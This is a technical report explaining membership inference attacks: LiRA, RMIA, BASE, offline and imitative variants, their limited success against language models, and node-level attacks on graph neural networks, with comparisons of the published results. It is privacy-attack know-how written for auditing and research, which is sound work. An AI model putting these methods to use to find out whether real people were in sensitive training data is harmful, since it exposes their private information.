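LiRA needs enough shadow models to estimate two curves for every record. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri proposed RMIA in 2024 for attackers who can train only a few. As Lassila and colleagues describe it, RMIA tests whether a training set containing Carla's record explains the target model better than one in which another person's record replaces hers. The attacker repeats this test with many other people's records from the population. Carla's score is the share of tests in which the first explanation is at least γ times as likely as the second, where γ is a number the attacker chooses.

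Lassila and colleagues started from the best possible rule, which would calculate the probability of membership given everything the attacker knows. The exact calculation requires averaging over every model that training could have produced. Their BASE attack replaces this with an average over the available shadow models. If λ is the probability of membership before the attack, ℓ is the target's loss on the record, and ℓ₁ to ℓ_K are the losses of K shadow models, the score is

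P(member) = σ( −ℓ − ln[(e^(−ℓ₁) + … + e^(−ℓ_K))/K] + ln[λ/(1 − λ)] ),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Because ℓ is −ln *p*, each e^(−ℓ) is just the probability that a model gives the correct class. Writing *p* for the target's probability and *m* for the shadow models' average, the formula becomes

odds of membership = (*p*/*m*) × λ/(1 − λ).

When membership and non-membership are equally likely beforehand, λ/(1 − λ) is 1 and the score is *p*/(*p* + *m*). Half the shadow models trained on Carla's record and half did not, so their average for her is 0.60. Her score is 0.951/(0.951 + 0.60), or about 0.61. David's is 0.951/(0.951 + 0.94), or about 0.50, the same as before the attack.

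Carla's score of 0.61 looks low next to a likelihood ratio of over 2,000 because BASE averages over all the shadow models. Half of them trained on her record, so the average probability they give the correct outcome cannot fall much below half the average for that group. Even if the out models gave the correct outcome zero probability, a target that behaved like a typical in model would score only about two-thirds. BASE is therefore more useful for ranking records than as a literal probability. In Lassila and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with 32 shadow models, the cut-off for a 1% false positive rate was a score of about 0.63, so Carla's record would narrowly miss being classified as a member.

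Lassila and colleagues proved that BASE and RMIA are equivalent when γ is 1. In that case, RMIA's score for a record is the share of the population whose ratio *p*/*m* is no higher than the record's own. Converting the ratios into ranks changes the scores but not their order, so Carla, whose ratio is 1.59, still ranks above David, whose ratio is 1.01. For every cut-off on one attack, there is therefore a cut-off on the other that gives exactly the same predictions. BASE needs fewer queries because the attacker only has to query the models with the records under test. RMIA also requires queries for the comparison records, and using a small sample of them can weaken the attack.

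The equivalence also helps explain a problem with setting RMIA's threshold. Its inventors suggested that a threshold of 0.99 should give a false positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, Lassila and colleagues found that it gave a rate of 0.11% and caught 1.9% of members. The attack could have caught 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. A threshold of 0.99 selects the top 1% of the comparison pool. Half of that pool were members, and they made up most of the top 1%.

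### Online and offline attacks

The attacks above are *online*, meaning that the attacker trains some shadow models on the record being judged. Each new batch of records therefore requires new shadow models. In an *offline* attack, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the records to be judged later. These models are all out models, and the attacker can reuse them indefinitely.

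Offline LiRA fits only the "out" curve and measures how surprising the target's confidence would be for a non-member. For Carla, the target's confidence is almost four standard deviations above the out models' mean. The attack cannot check whether that value is also typical of members.

Offline BASE uses the same formula as online BASE but raises the shadow models' average to a power α between 0 and 1, to make up for the missing in models. Carla's out models average 0.30, and an α of 0.42 would turn this into 0.60, the same as her online average. However, the attacker has to use the same α for every record, even though the right correction varies between records. The attacker can choose α by treating a shadow model as the target and seeing which value works best.

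Studies differ on how much the attacker loses by working offline. Carlini and colleagues found that offline LiRA's TPR at a 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower than that of the online attack with the same number of shadow models. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found a much larger loss on CIFAR-10, where the TPR fell from 10.3% online to 3.3% offline. Their offline attack used only the out models among the online attack's 256 shadow models, so it had half as many.

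An auditor with a fixed list of records can run the online attack on all of them with one set of shadow models. The auditor trains each model on a random half of the list, so that every record has equal numbers of in and out models. Then 256 shadow models are enough for the whole list, whether it has ten records or 50,000.

This still takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train each CIFAR model, or roughly 26 hours for 256 models trained one after another. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that a full LiRA run on CIFAR-10 takes around six days on one A100, a high-end graphics processor. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit from training more than 64 shadow models. With fewer than 64, LiRA quickly gets worse, and using one shared variance for all records works better than estimating a separate one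 for each.

### How the methods rank

Which attack does best depends largely on the number of shadow models. With 8 shadow models on CIFAR-10, Lassila and colleagues found that BASE and RMIA identified 5.2% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 3.6% for LiRA. With 32, BASE and RMIA identified 5.9% and LiRA 5.2%, a smaller gap than the typical variation between target models. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes RMIA as matching LiRA when the attacker can train many shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues cite evidence that with more than 128 shadow models, LiRA finds substantially more members than RMIA at a 0.1% FPR. In September 2026, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* still called LiRA the main benchmark for new attacks.

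In May 2026, a full-pipeline evaluation by Chen and colleagues seemed to contradict this. They compared LiRA and RMIA with simpler "metric" attacks, which put cut-offs on a single score such as Song and Mittal's entropy score. The table gives results with settings chosen using the target's true membership list.

| Data | Measure | LiRA | RMIA | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 59.2% | 56.5% | 66.2% |
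| | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 1.38% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 74.2% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 2.50% | 9.44% | 8.92% |
| ImageNet100 | Accuracy | 60.3% | 60.6% | 63.0% |
| | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.36% | 0.68% | 6.35% |

The entropy score was the most accurate on all three datasets. But at a 0.1% FPR, LiRA was ahead on CIFAR-10 and RMIA on CIFAR-100, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that metric attacks were consistently better on every measure. RMIA (60.3%) and LiRA (59.7%) were also more accurate than the entropy score on ImageNet100 when the attacker had to choose the settings using shadow models alone.

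Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models for each attack that needed them, which is far too few to estimate a bell curve for each record. LiRA's TPR of 2.5% on CIFAR-100 is far below the 27.6% that Carlini and colleagues reached with 256 shadow models, though the target models also differed, so the comparison is rough. The 2026 results are good evidence that an attacker who can train only a few shadow models should try a simple score first, but we can learn little from them about how LiRA performs with the number of shadow models it was designed for.

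Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that judges each record separately without shadow models. It trains one extra model on non-members to predict, from a record, how confident the target would be if it had not trained on that record. This quantile attack was 80.5% accurate on CIFAR-100 whether or not the attacker had the true membership list. On a model first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-100, it was 72.6% accurate, compared with 65.9% for RMIA and 59.9% for LiRA. But it identified few members when false positives had to be rare, with a TPR of 0.24% at a 0.1% FPR on the ordinary CIFAR-100 model.

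Even with many shadow models, LiRA's success depends on how the target was trained. Jebreel and colleagues used 256 shadow models to attack CIFAR-10 models with different protections against overfitting. Their baseline followed the original LiRA training setup. Its accuracy was only six points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, but its average loss was 71 times as high. LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a 0.1% FPR, and 2.7% when the model had stronger protections, such as more varied copies of the training pictures. When the model was also pretrained on ImageNet, LiRA identified 0.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

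They then made the attacker choose the threshold from shadow models, as a real attacker would have to. On the CIFAR-10 models with stronger protections, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, with large differences between targets. About 91% of LiRA's accusations would be correct if one in ten of the records tested were members, but only about 67% would be if one in a hundred were. When they repeated the whole procedure, LiRA flagged a considerably different set of records at such strict thresholds, although its ranking of records was more stable.

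### Making shadow models imitate the target

Attackers train ordinary shadow models with the target's training procedure but without using the target's outputs. Two models trained the same way on different random samples can give quite different outputs for the same record, so attackers need many shadow models to average out the variation. Du and colleagues' *imitative* attack reduces the variation by training the shadow models on the target's outputs.

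1. The attacker queries the target with records from their own dataset, which are very unlikely to be in the target's training data. They train a model to reproduce the resulting posteriors. This is an out model, because it copies how the target treats non-members.
2. The attacker continues training that model in the ordinary way on some chosen "pivot" records, using their correct labels. The result is an in model for the pivots.
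3. For each record under test, the attacker finds similar pivots and uses the in model's confidence on them to estimate how the target would treat the record if it were a member.
4. The attacker checks whether the target's actual confidence is closer to this estimate or to the out models' confidence on the record.

In step 1, errors in the probabilities of the correct class and the most likely wrong class count for more than errors in other classes' probabilities, because the attack's score is the difference between the logarithms of the first two. With 100 classes, they count 11 times as much.

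Step 3 lets the attack work offline, since the attacker never has to train on the record under test. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, another 2025 paper by Du and others, also uses similar records. Its *proxy* attack uses ordinary shadow models and looks up how they behave on similar records from their training data.

The paper's *cascading* attack works online and uses the fact that an attacker usually tests many records against the same target. The attacker first runs an attack such as LiRA and picks out the records with the clearest results. They then train new shadow models on data that includes the apparent members among these records and excludes the apparent non-members. This makes the shadow models' training sets more like the target's, which helps with the harder records. The attacker can repeat the process, but an early mistake can carry over into later rounds.

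Du and colleagues report that the imitative attack found more than nine times as many members as the proxy attack on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, at a 0.001% FPR. The imitative attack needed 5% of the computation because its training takes less, but the attacker still has to send the target a whole dataset of queries.

### Language models

Training dozens of copies is practical for small image classifiers but takes an enormous amount of compute for large language models. Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences. LiRA identified 1.4% of the training sentences at a 0.1% FPR, which is 14 times the rate from guessing. An older attack, which compares each sentence's loss with its average loss on out models, did almost as well, at 1.1%.

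In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues scaled LiRA up to models with GPT-2's design and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web text. The attack could beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under practical training conditions. Many individual verdicts depended so heavily on the randomness of training that they were statistically no different from coin flips.

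## What counts as a member when the data form a graph

The attacks so far treat each record separately. The hospital's model, for example, bases its output on one patient's data alone. Many datasets also record how people are connected, and some models use those connections. *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who has a list of people with COVID-19 and knows which of them are friends. She trains a model on this network to study what contributes to infection. An attacker who could work out who was in the training data would have the list of infected people, even if the model never received any medical information.

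The attacker can query such a model about a person with or without that person's friends, and some of those friends may have been in the training data too. This makes it less obvious what a "member" is.

### Message passing

A *graph* consists of *nodes*, such as people, and *edges*, which each connect two nodes, such as two friends. Two nodes with an edge between them are neighbours. Each node has *features*, a list of numbers that describe it, and belongs to a class. A *graph neural network* (GNN) predicts a node's class from the features of that node and nearby nodes.

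The network works in rounds, called layers. Each node *v* starts with its features as its *representation*, *h*_v. In every layer, the network combines the representations of the node's neighbours into one message, then uses the message to update the node's own representation:

message_v = AGGREGATE(*h*_u for every neighbour *u* of *v*)

new *h*_v = UPDATE(*h*_v, message_v)

This is *message passing*. After the last layer, the network converts each node's representation into posteriors.

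Suppose four people form a chain of friends, Ella–Farid–Grace–Hugo, and the only feature is how many hours a week each spends in crowded places: 8, 4, 0 and 12. In a very simple GNN, each layer replaces a person's number with the average of their own number and their friends' numbers. After one layer, Ella has (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and Farid has (8 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4. After two layers, Ella has (6 + 4)/2 = 5.

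Grace is not Ella's friend, but her number reached Ella through Farid. If Grace spent 6 hours in crowded places instead of 0, Farid would have 6 after the first layer and Ella would have 6 after the second. Hugo is three edges from Ella, so changing his number would not change her result. In general, a two-layer GNN's output for a node can depend on everything within two edges of that node, which is called its *2-hop neighbourhood*. With *k* layers, the output can depend on the *k*-hop neighbourhood.

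Graph neural networks typically have two layers. Wu, He and colleagues explain in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* that with more layers, the neighbourhoods of different nodes overlap more, and the network may give the nodes representations too similar to be useful.

Four designs appear in most research on membership inference, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate. In the formulas below, *W* is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

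The *graph convolutional network* (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, takes a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. Here *d* is a node's number of neighbours plus one, so nodes with many neighbours count for less:

new *h*_v = *f*(*W* · Σ *h*_u/√(*d*_u *d*_v)), summed over *v* and its neighbours.

*GraphSAGE*, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, places the node's own representation next to the average of its neighbours' instead of mixing them first. To save computation, it uses a random sample of the neighbours, for example 25 in one layer and 10 in the other:

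new *h*_v = *f*(*W* · [*h*_v, average of *h*_u over the neighbours]).

The *graph attention network* (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, calculate each weight α from the representations of the two nodes concerned, and scale the weights so that they add up to one:

new *h*_v = *f*(Σ α_vu *W* *h*_u), summed over *v* and its neighbours.

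The *graph isomorphism network* (GIN) adds the neighbours' representations together. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, chose a sum because an average is the same for one neighbour as for two identical ones. ε is a small adjustable number, and MLP is an ordinary neural network:

new *h*_v = MLP((1 + ε) *h*_v + Σ *h*_u), summed over the neighbours only.

### Transductive and inductive training

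Kipf and Welling tested their network on Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers in seven subjects, with citations as edges. They trained it with the words and citations of all 2,708 papers, but with the correct subjects of only 140, 20 from each subject. The task was to predict the subjects of other papers in the same graph. This is the *transductive* setting, in which the nodes to be classified are present during training.

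Membership is hard to define here because a paper could count as "used" if it was in the training graph, if its words affected the model's parameters, or if the network received its label. The training procedure calculates the loss only on the 140 labelled papers, but their representations include the words of every paper within two citations of them, so many unlabelled papers also affect the parameters. A paper more than two citations away from every labelled one was in the training graph too, but its words have no effect on the loss.

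He, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, take the first view and call attacks on transductive models "trivial". Such a model can only classify nodes that were in its training graph, so all of those nodes are members. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, instead call membership "ill-defined" in this setting. Lassila and colleagues see little privacy risk in the transductive setting, because the data holder mainly uses the model to label its own nodes and keeps control of the model. An outsider might still want to know whose labels the trainer had, which could be sensitive, but that is a different question from who was in the data.

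In the *inductive* setting, the model trains on one set of nodes and then classifies nodes that were not in that set. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this purpose, since services such as Reddit and YouTube constantly gain new posts and users. Veličković and colleagues evaluated their network inductively on graphs of protein interactions in human tissues. They trained it on 20 graphs, tuned it on two more and tested it on another two that it had never processed.

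When researchers take the training nodes from one large graph, they remove the other nodes and every edge connected to them. Membership is then clear, because each node was either in the training graph or not. Whether the setting is inductive or transductive depends more on how the trainer handles the data than on the design of the network. GCNs began as transductive models, but both Khosla and Olatunji et al. trained them inductively and attacked them.

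In the inductive setting, a member is thus a node that the trainer selected for the training graph. Yıldırım and Khosla give an example in which the selection is secret. A social network trains a model on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable, perhaps because of posts they deleted or help pages they visited. Their friendships and age ranges may be public, but membership would reveal that the company had flagged them. Non-membership can also be sensitive. If a company trains a model on the employees it has shortlisted for leadership, an employee who finds out they are not a member learns that they were passed over.

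### A node with a neighbourhood

The two settings also differ in how people query the model. As Wu and colleagues describe it, a user of a transductive model submits only a node's identifier, and the model already has the graph. A user of an inductive model must supply the node's features and any neighbours and edges they want the model to consider, so an attacker must decide which neighbours to include.

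Khosla builds this into the definition of the attack. For a GNN with *L* layers, the input for a node *v* is

*z*_v = (*x*_v, *y*_v, *N*_L(*v*), the features of every node in *N*_L(*v*)),

where *x*_v is the node's features, *y*_v its class and *N*_L(*v*) its *L*-hop neighbourhood. In Khosla's version of the membership game, the training set is part of a larger graph, and the neighbourhood in the query comes from what the attacker knows of that graph, so it may differ from the one in training. The attacker still wins by classifying the node correctly, whatever neighbourhood the query includes.

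An attacker might know people's features but none of their connections, or might know the whole graph, for example if friendships were public. Khosla expects most real attackers to fall between these extremes, with partial or inaccurate knowledge of the connections. Lassila and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole graph. They accept that this attacker is stronger than many real ones, because an audit should err on the side of caution.

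An attacker who knows the full graph still doesn't know which neighbours a member had in training. To reconstruct the training neighbourhood, the attacker would have to leave out all the non-members, without knowing who they are. The training graph may also lack some edges between members. In contact tracing, for example, investigators might start with a few patients and follow up some of each patient's contacts. If the training graph contains only the connections the investigators followed, two people in it may know each other without an edge between them.

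Olatunji and colleagues defined two settings that differ on this point:

- In *train on subgraph, test on full graph* (TSTF), the training graph is part of a larger connected network. The attacker has the whole network, including edges between members and non-members, but does not know which part the trainer used.
- In *train on subgraph, test on subgraph* (TSTS), no edges connect members to non-members. The attacker again has all the data and does not know which part the trainer used, but any member's neighbourhood is exactly the one it had in training.

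TSTS would suit a model trained on one of two schools whose pupils have no friends in common. TSTF is closer to the COVID-19 study, since infected people also have friends who are not on the researcher's list. The choice can greatly change how many neighbours a query includes. In a Reddit dataset that Olatunji and colleagues used, a post had on average 492 neighbours in the full graph and about 70 in the TSTS training graph.

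### Nodes, edges, graphs and structures

*A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses "membership inference" for attacks on nodes, edges and subgraphs. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) also lists attacks on whole graphs. The main targets are as follows.

| Target | What the attacker wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Was this node in the training graph? | Was this person in the study? |
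| Edge | Did the training graph connect these two nodes? | Were these two participants friends? |
| Whole graph | Was this graph one of the training records? | Was this molecule in a company's data? |
| Structure | Did these nodes form a certain pattern in the training graph? | Did these five participants all know each other? |

Attacks on whole graphs are the most similar to those in earlier sections. For a model that predicts whether molecules are toxic, each molecule is a separate record, a graph whose nodes are atoms, and the model's output for one molecule does not depend on the others.

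Edge attacks usually start from nodes that the attacker already knows to be members. Wu and colleagues' attacker takes two nodes from the training graph and tries to find out whether an edge connected them. If the graph records friendships among people in a study, a node attack could reveal that two people were in the study without revealing whether they were friends.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Subgraph Structure Membership Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, look for larger patterns, such as a path through several nodes or a clique, in which every node is connected to every other. Their attack consistently did better than testing each possible edge separately and combining the answers.

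The rest of the report is about node membership, and "0-hop" and "2-hop" describe the query that the attacker sends. In He and colleagues' *0-hop query*, the attacker submits a node's features alone, adding an edge from the node to itself because GNNs need a graph as input. In a *2-hop query*, the attacker submits the node with whatever nodes and edges they know of within two steps of it. The surrounding nodes may include both members and non-members. With either query, the attacker is trying to find out whether the central node was in the training graph.

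Wu and colleagues use 0-hop, 1-hop and 2-hop queries to infer edges, such as friendships. Their attacker queries the model about each of two nodes and compares the outputs. A 2-hop query can also help to reveal whether one person was in a study, so the number of hops does not indicate what an attack is trying to infer.

### A member with new neighbours

Suppose the researcher trained the simple GNN on Ella and Farid but not on Grace or Hugo. The training graph had only the edge between Ella and Farid, so both had 6 after each layer. An attacker who knows the whole chain of friends and sends a 2-hop query about Ella gets 5, because the query includes Grace. A 0-hop query averages Ella's number only with itself, which gives 8. Neither query matches the input the model had for Ella in training.

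Ella is still a member in both cases, because the researcher used her data. A stricter definition would count only the exact combination of node and neighbourhood that the model trained on. Ella would then stop being a member as soon as the attacker added Grace to the query, although finding out that she was in the study would harm her just as much. Olatunji and colleagues avoid this in their problem statement by explicitly allowing the attacker's neighbourhood to differ from the one in training.

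New neighbours can nevertheless make a member much harder to recognise. Khosla trained GCNs on a random 10% of Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles grouped by how much traffic they get. The articles had about 2.8 neighbours each in the training graphs, compared with 27.6 in the full graph. When queried with their training edges, the models classified 94.5% of their training articles correctly. The same models classified 86.3% of the same articles correctly with no edges, and 56.8% with every edge in the full graph. An attacker who queried with the full graph and looked for confident, correct answers would probably miss many of these members.

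The drop in accuracy depends on the data and the design of the network. Connected articles in Chameleon often belong to different classes, so extra neighbours can easily mislead a GCN. In Cora, where neighbours usually share a subject, accuracy on training papers fell only from 98.7% to 95.8% in the same test. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours, and its accuracy on Chameleon fell from 99.2% to 93.3%.

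Conversely, a non-member can look like a member. A 2-hop query about Grace includes Ella and Farid, so the model's output for her depends partly on features it trained on. Grace is still a non-member, so labeling her a member because of that output is a false positive.

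## The 0-hop, 2-hop and combined attacks

It isn't obvious which query about Ella an attacker should send, because neither matched the input the model had for her in training. So He and colleagues tried each query alone, and also a combined attack that uses the answers to both. They attacked three GNN designs on four datasets: the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and the larger Cora-full, and Lastfm, which connects users of a music service.

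For a 0-hop query about a person, the attacker needs only that person's features. A complete 2-hop query also requires knowing who the person's friends and friends' friends are, and the features of all of them. If everyone has ten friends, that could be 100 other people.

### The procedure

The method is close to the one-shadow attack described earlier, but it uses GNNs in place of ordinary models. In the experiments, the researchers act as both the trainer and the attacker.

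1. Divide the nodes into a target half and a shadow half. Divide each half again into training nodes and held-out nodes, which makes four parts.
2. Train the target GNN on the target half's training nodes and the edges between them. These nodes are the members, and the target half's held-out nodes are the non-members.
3. Train one shadow GNN in the same way on the shadow half's training nodes.
4. Query the shadow GNN about every node in the shadow half. Send a 0-hop query for the 0-hop attack, a 2-hop query for the 2-hop attack, and both for the combined attack.
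5. Keep the two largest posteriors from each query and label them "in" or "out".
6. Train an attack classifier on the labelled posteriors. Each of the three attacks has its own classifier.
7. Query the target GNN about a node in the same way and give the two largest posteriors to the classifier.

The neighborhood in a 2-hop query may be incomplete and may include both members and non-members. If the shadow queries mix "in" and "out" nodes in the same way, the attack classifier is trained on the kind of query it will later classify.

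The classifier for the combined attack is a network that joins the results of the two queries, so it takes four numbers as input. As in the one-shadow attack, keeping only the largest posteriors discards which classes they belong to. Suppose the target gives a paper 0.80 for "neural networks" in the 0-hop query and 0.80 for "genetic algorithms" in the 2-hop query. The classifier receives 0.80 twice, as it would if the target had predicted the same subject both times. It therefore can't learn whether members keep their predicted class more often than non-members when the query omits their neighbours.

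Dividing a graph into four parts also removes most of its edges. A random division puts a node's neighbour in the same part as the node a quarter of the time. A paper with four neighbours in the full graph therefore keeps one on average, and about 32% of such papers keep none. The target model trains on those 32% without any neighbours, so its training input for them is close to the input in a 0-hop query.

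### What a 0-hop query measures

Without neighbours, a GNN works like an ordinary neural network that takes one record's features and returns posteriors. The edge from the node to itself, or self-loop, makes the node its own neighbour, so the formulas from the previous section become much simpler:

- GCN and GAT: new *h*_v = *f*(*W* *h*_v)
- GraphSAGE: new *h*_v = *f*(*W* · [*h*_v, *h*_v])
- GIN: new *h*_v = MLP((2 + ε) *h*_v)

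A GraphSAGE model that averages over neighbours gives a lone node with a self-loop the same output as a node surrounded entirely by exact copies of itself. A GIN adds its neighbours together, so it gives the lone node the same output as a node whose only neighbour is an exact copy of it.

An attacker could treat the result as an ordinary model and use any attack from the earlier sections. However, the GNN was trained on nodes together with their neighbours, whereas an ordinary model is trained on single records, the same kind of input the attacker sends. Training the GNN lowered the loss on each node combined with its neighbours, and lowered the loss on the node alone only as a side effect.

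A very small model shows the difference. Suppose it has one layer and predicts a score from two weights:

score = *a* × own hours + *b* × average of the neighbours' hours.

The researcher trains it on Ella (8 hours) and Farid (4 hours), who are each other's only neighbour in the training graph. The correct score is 1 for Ella and 0 for Farid. The weights *a* = 1/6 and *b* = −1/12 give exactly these scores, since 8/6 − 4/12 = 1 and 4/6 − 8/12 = 0.

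In a 0-hop query with a self-loop, both weights apply to the person's own hours, so the score is hours/12. Ella gets 0.67 and Farid gets 0.33. Both scores are on the correct side of one half, but the model no longer fits them perfectly. Hugo, a non-member with 12 hours, gets a score of 1. If his correct score is 1, the model would appear to fit him better than either member in a 0-hop attack.

The graph also helps the attacker in one way. In an ordinary model, a record affects training only through its own loss. In a GNN, Farid's features also enter the prediction for Ella, so training adjusts the weights to his features when it lowers her loss. A member with many neighbours in the training graph contributes to many predictions during training, each of which could leave some trace in the weights, whereas a non-member contributes to none.

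A 0-hop query contains no other person's features, so any sign of membership in its output must come from the model's weights. The output of a 2-hop query also depends on who else the attacker included.

Operators would struggle to block 0-hop queries, because new users of a social network have no connections and operators of inductive models usually want predictions for them.

### Results on Cora

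Against GraphSAGE models trained on Cora, He and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0-hop | The node's features | 0.754 |
| 2-hop | The node's features and its surroundings | 0.671 |
| Combined | The same as for 2-hop | 0.767 |

The 2-hop attacker knew more than the 0-hop attacker and did considerably worse. Having both outputs helped only slightly.

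He and colleagues found that the 2-hop attack's extra errors were false positives, or non-members mistaken for members. The two attacks differ in accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. With equal numbers of members and non-members, and the same share of members found, the 2-hop attack's false positive rate must be 16.6 points higher. An attacker using it to look for 1,000 patients in a city of a million would wrongly identify about 166,000 more people as patients.

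The chain of friends shows how a node's neighbours can produce false positives. In 0-hop queries, the GNN that averages twice returns 4 for Farid, a member, and 0 for Grace, a non-member. In 2-hop queries it returns 5.1 for both, because each result is largely an average over the same people. No attack classifier could use that number to tell them apart. The next section examines when neighbours have this effect and when they expose members instead.

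The combined attack can help where each query is misleading in a different way. Suppose an attacker asks about four papers and keeps the two largest posteriors from each query:

| Paper | Status | 0-hop query | 2-hop query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | member | 0.93, 0.04 | 0.96, 0.02 |
| B | member | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.97, 0.01 |
| C | non-member | 0.80, 0.11 | 0.70, 0.19 |
| D | non-member | 0.45, 0.31 | 0.96, 0.02 |

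No cut-off on the 0-hop outputs separates members from non-members, because the model is more confident about C than about B. The 2-hop outputs don't separate them either, because D's neighbours make it look just like A. A combined classifier that required a largest posterior above 0.9 in the 2-hop output and above 0.6 in the 0-hop output would classify all four nodes correctly.

On Cora, the combined attack beat the 0-hop attack by 1.3 percentage points, a smaller gain than we would expect if many papers were like B, C and D. If Cora's 2,708 papers were divided into four equal parts of 677, the test would cover 1,354 members and non-members in total, and 1.3 points would be about 18 papers. A different random division of the graph could plausibly change the result by that much, so the Cora figures alone are weak evidence that the second query helps the attacker.

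In a 2023 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe the combined attack as better than the 0-hop and 2-hop attacks because it draws on the strengths of both. A later test of the classifiers gave a different result.

### The 2025 retest

Lassila and colleagues used two node-level attack classifiers as baselines for their own attacks. One used the outputs of 0-hop queries, and the other used the outputs of 0-hop and 2-hop queries together, a form of the combined attack. They did not include a classifier that used 2-hop outputs alone.

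They tried to strengthen the baselines by pooling outputs from several shadow models, as in the original shadow-model attack. They tested each attack on ten target models per dataset. Besides Cora and Citeseer, they used PubMed (medical papers), Flickr (photographs), Amazon-Photo (photography products) and GitHub (software developers). The table gives the average AUC and the gap between the target's training and test accuracy in percentage points.

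| Data and target design | Accuracy gap | 0-hop, 8 shadow models | 0-hop and 2-hop, 8 shadow models | 0-hop, 128 shadow models | 0-hop and 2-hop, 128 shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 14.9 | 0.691 | 0.642 | 0.723 | 0.669 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 18.1 | 0.732 | 0.655 | 0.743 | 0.686 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 9.0 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.511 |
| Flickr, GCN | 10.1 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
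| Amazon-Photo, GAT | 8.7 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.543 | 0.513 |
| GitHub, GraphSAGE | 9.3 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

On Cora and Citeseer, adding the 2-hop outputs made the attack worse by 5 to 8 percentage points. The standard deviation across target models was about 1 to 2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On PubMed, Flickr and GitHub, both classifiers did about as well as guessing, with no real difference between them. Amazon-Photo was almost as difficult to attack, but the 0-hop attack had a small lead there too with 128 shadow models.

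The classifiers clearly worked on only two datasets, the two whose target models overfitted most. These datasets were also the smallest, at about 3,000 nodes each, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to overfitting.

Even on these two datasets, the classifiers identified few members with confidence. At a 1% FPR with eight shadow models, the 0-hop version found 3.1% of members on Cora and 5.2% on Citeseer. Adding the 2-hop outputs changed these figures to 3.3% and 3.0%. The improvement on Cora is well within the variation between target models. It also reversed with 128 shadow models, when the 0-hop version found 4.4% of members and the combined version found 2.7%.

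The attack classifiers scored near chance on PubMed, Flickr and GitHub, so an auditor who used only them would have missed the leakage on three of the six datasets. BASE compares the target's confidence on each node with the shadow models' confidence on the same node. It reached AUCs of 0.572, 0.562 and 0.545 on these three datasets, using the same eight shadow models and ignoring the graph. On Cora, it found 15.7% of members at a 1% FPR, about five times as many as either classifier. An attack classifier applies one rule to all nodes, so it has the same weakness on graphs as it had with Carla and David.

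### Why the results differ

The disagreement is about the benefit of adding 2-hop outputs. In principle, adding them should never hurt much, because a combined classifier could ignore them and match the 0-hop attack. If it does worse, it either was trained badly or learned a pattern on the shadow models that doesn't hold for the target model.

Too few examples could cause this, because a classifier with more inputs can fit noise more easily. But Lassila and colleagues still found the problem when they used sixteen times as many shadow models. The gap between the two versions narrowed from 7.7 to 5.7 points on Citeseer but grew slightly on Cora, from 4.9 to 5.4. The extra shadow models were all trained on parts of the same graph, so they added new outputs but no new nodes.

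A more likely cause is the way the retest built its 2-hop queries. Lassila and colleagues removed a random half of the edges from each query. This roughly matches the number of neighbours a member had in training, because their shadow models trained on half of the nodes. But the remaining edges are a random selection, not the ones used in training. A node two steps away stays connected through a given path only if both edges are kept, which happens a quarter of the time. The 2-hop output therefore depends partly on chance, which could easily hide a weak signal. Repeating the comparison with all the edges would show how much of the loss comes from removing them.

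The training graphs were also sparser in the 2021 experiment, where He and colleagues' four-way division left members with about a quarter of their neighbours, compared with half in the retest. In a sparser graph, a 2-hop query includes fewer people, and more members have few or no neighbours during training. This should make 0-hop queries more effective in the 2021 experiment, but the effect on the combined attack is harder to predict. Lassila and colleagues chose not to use separate shadow and target graphs partly because splitting an already sparse graph leaves very few edges. Their attacker instead drew shadow graphs from the full graph, which contained the target's training nodes. That attacker knows more than He and colleagues' attacker, so this difference can't explain why the retest's attacks were weaker.

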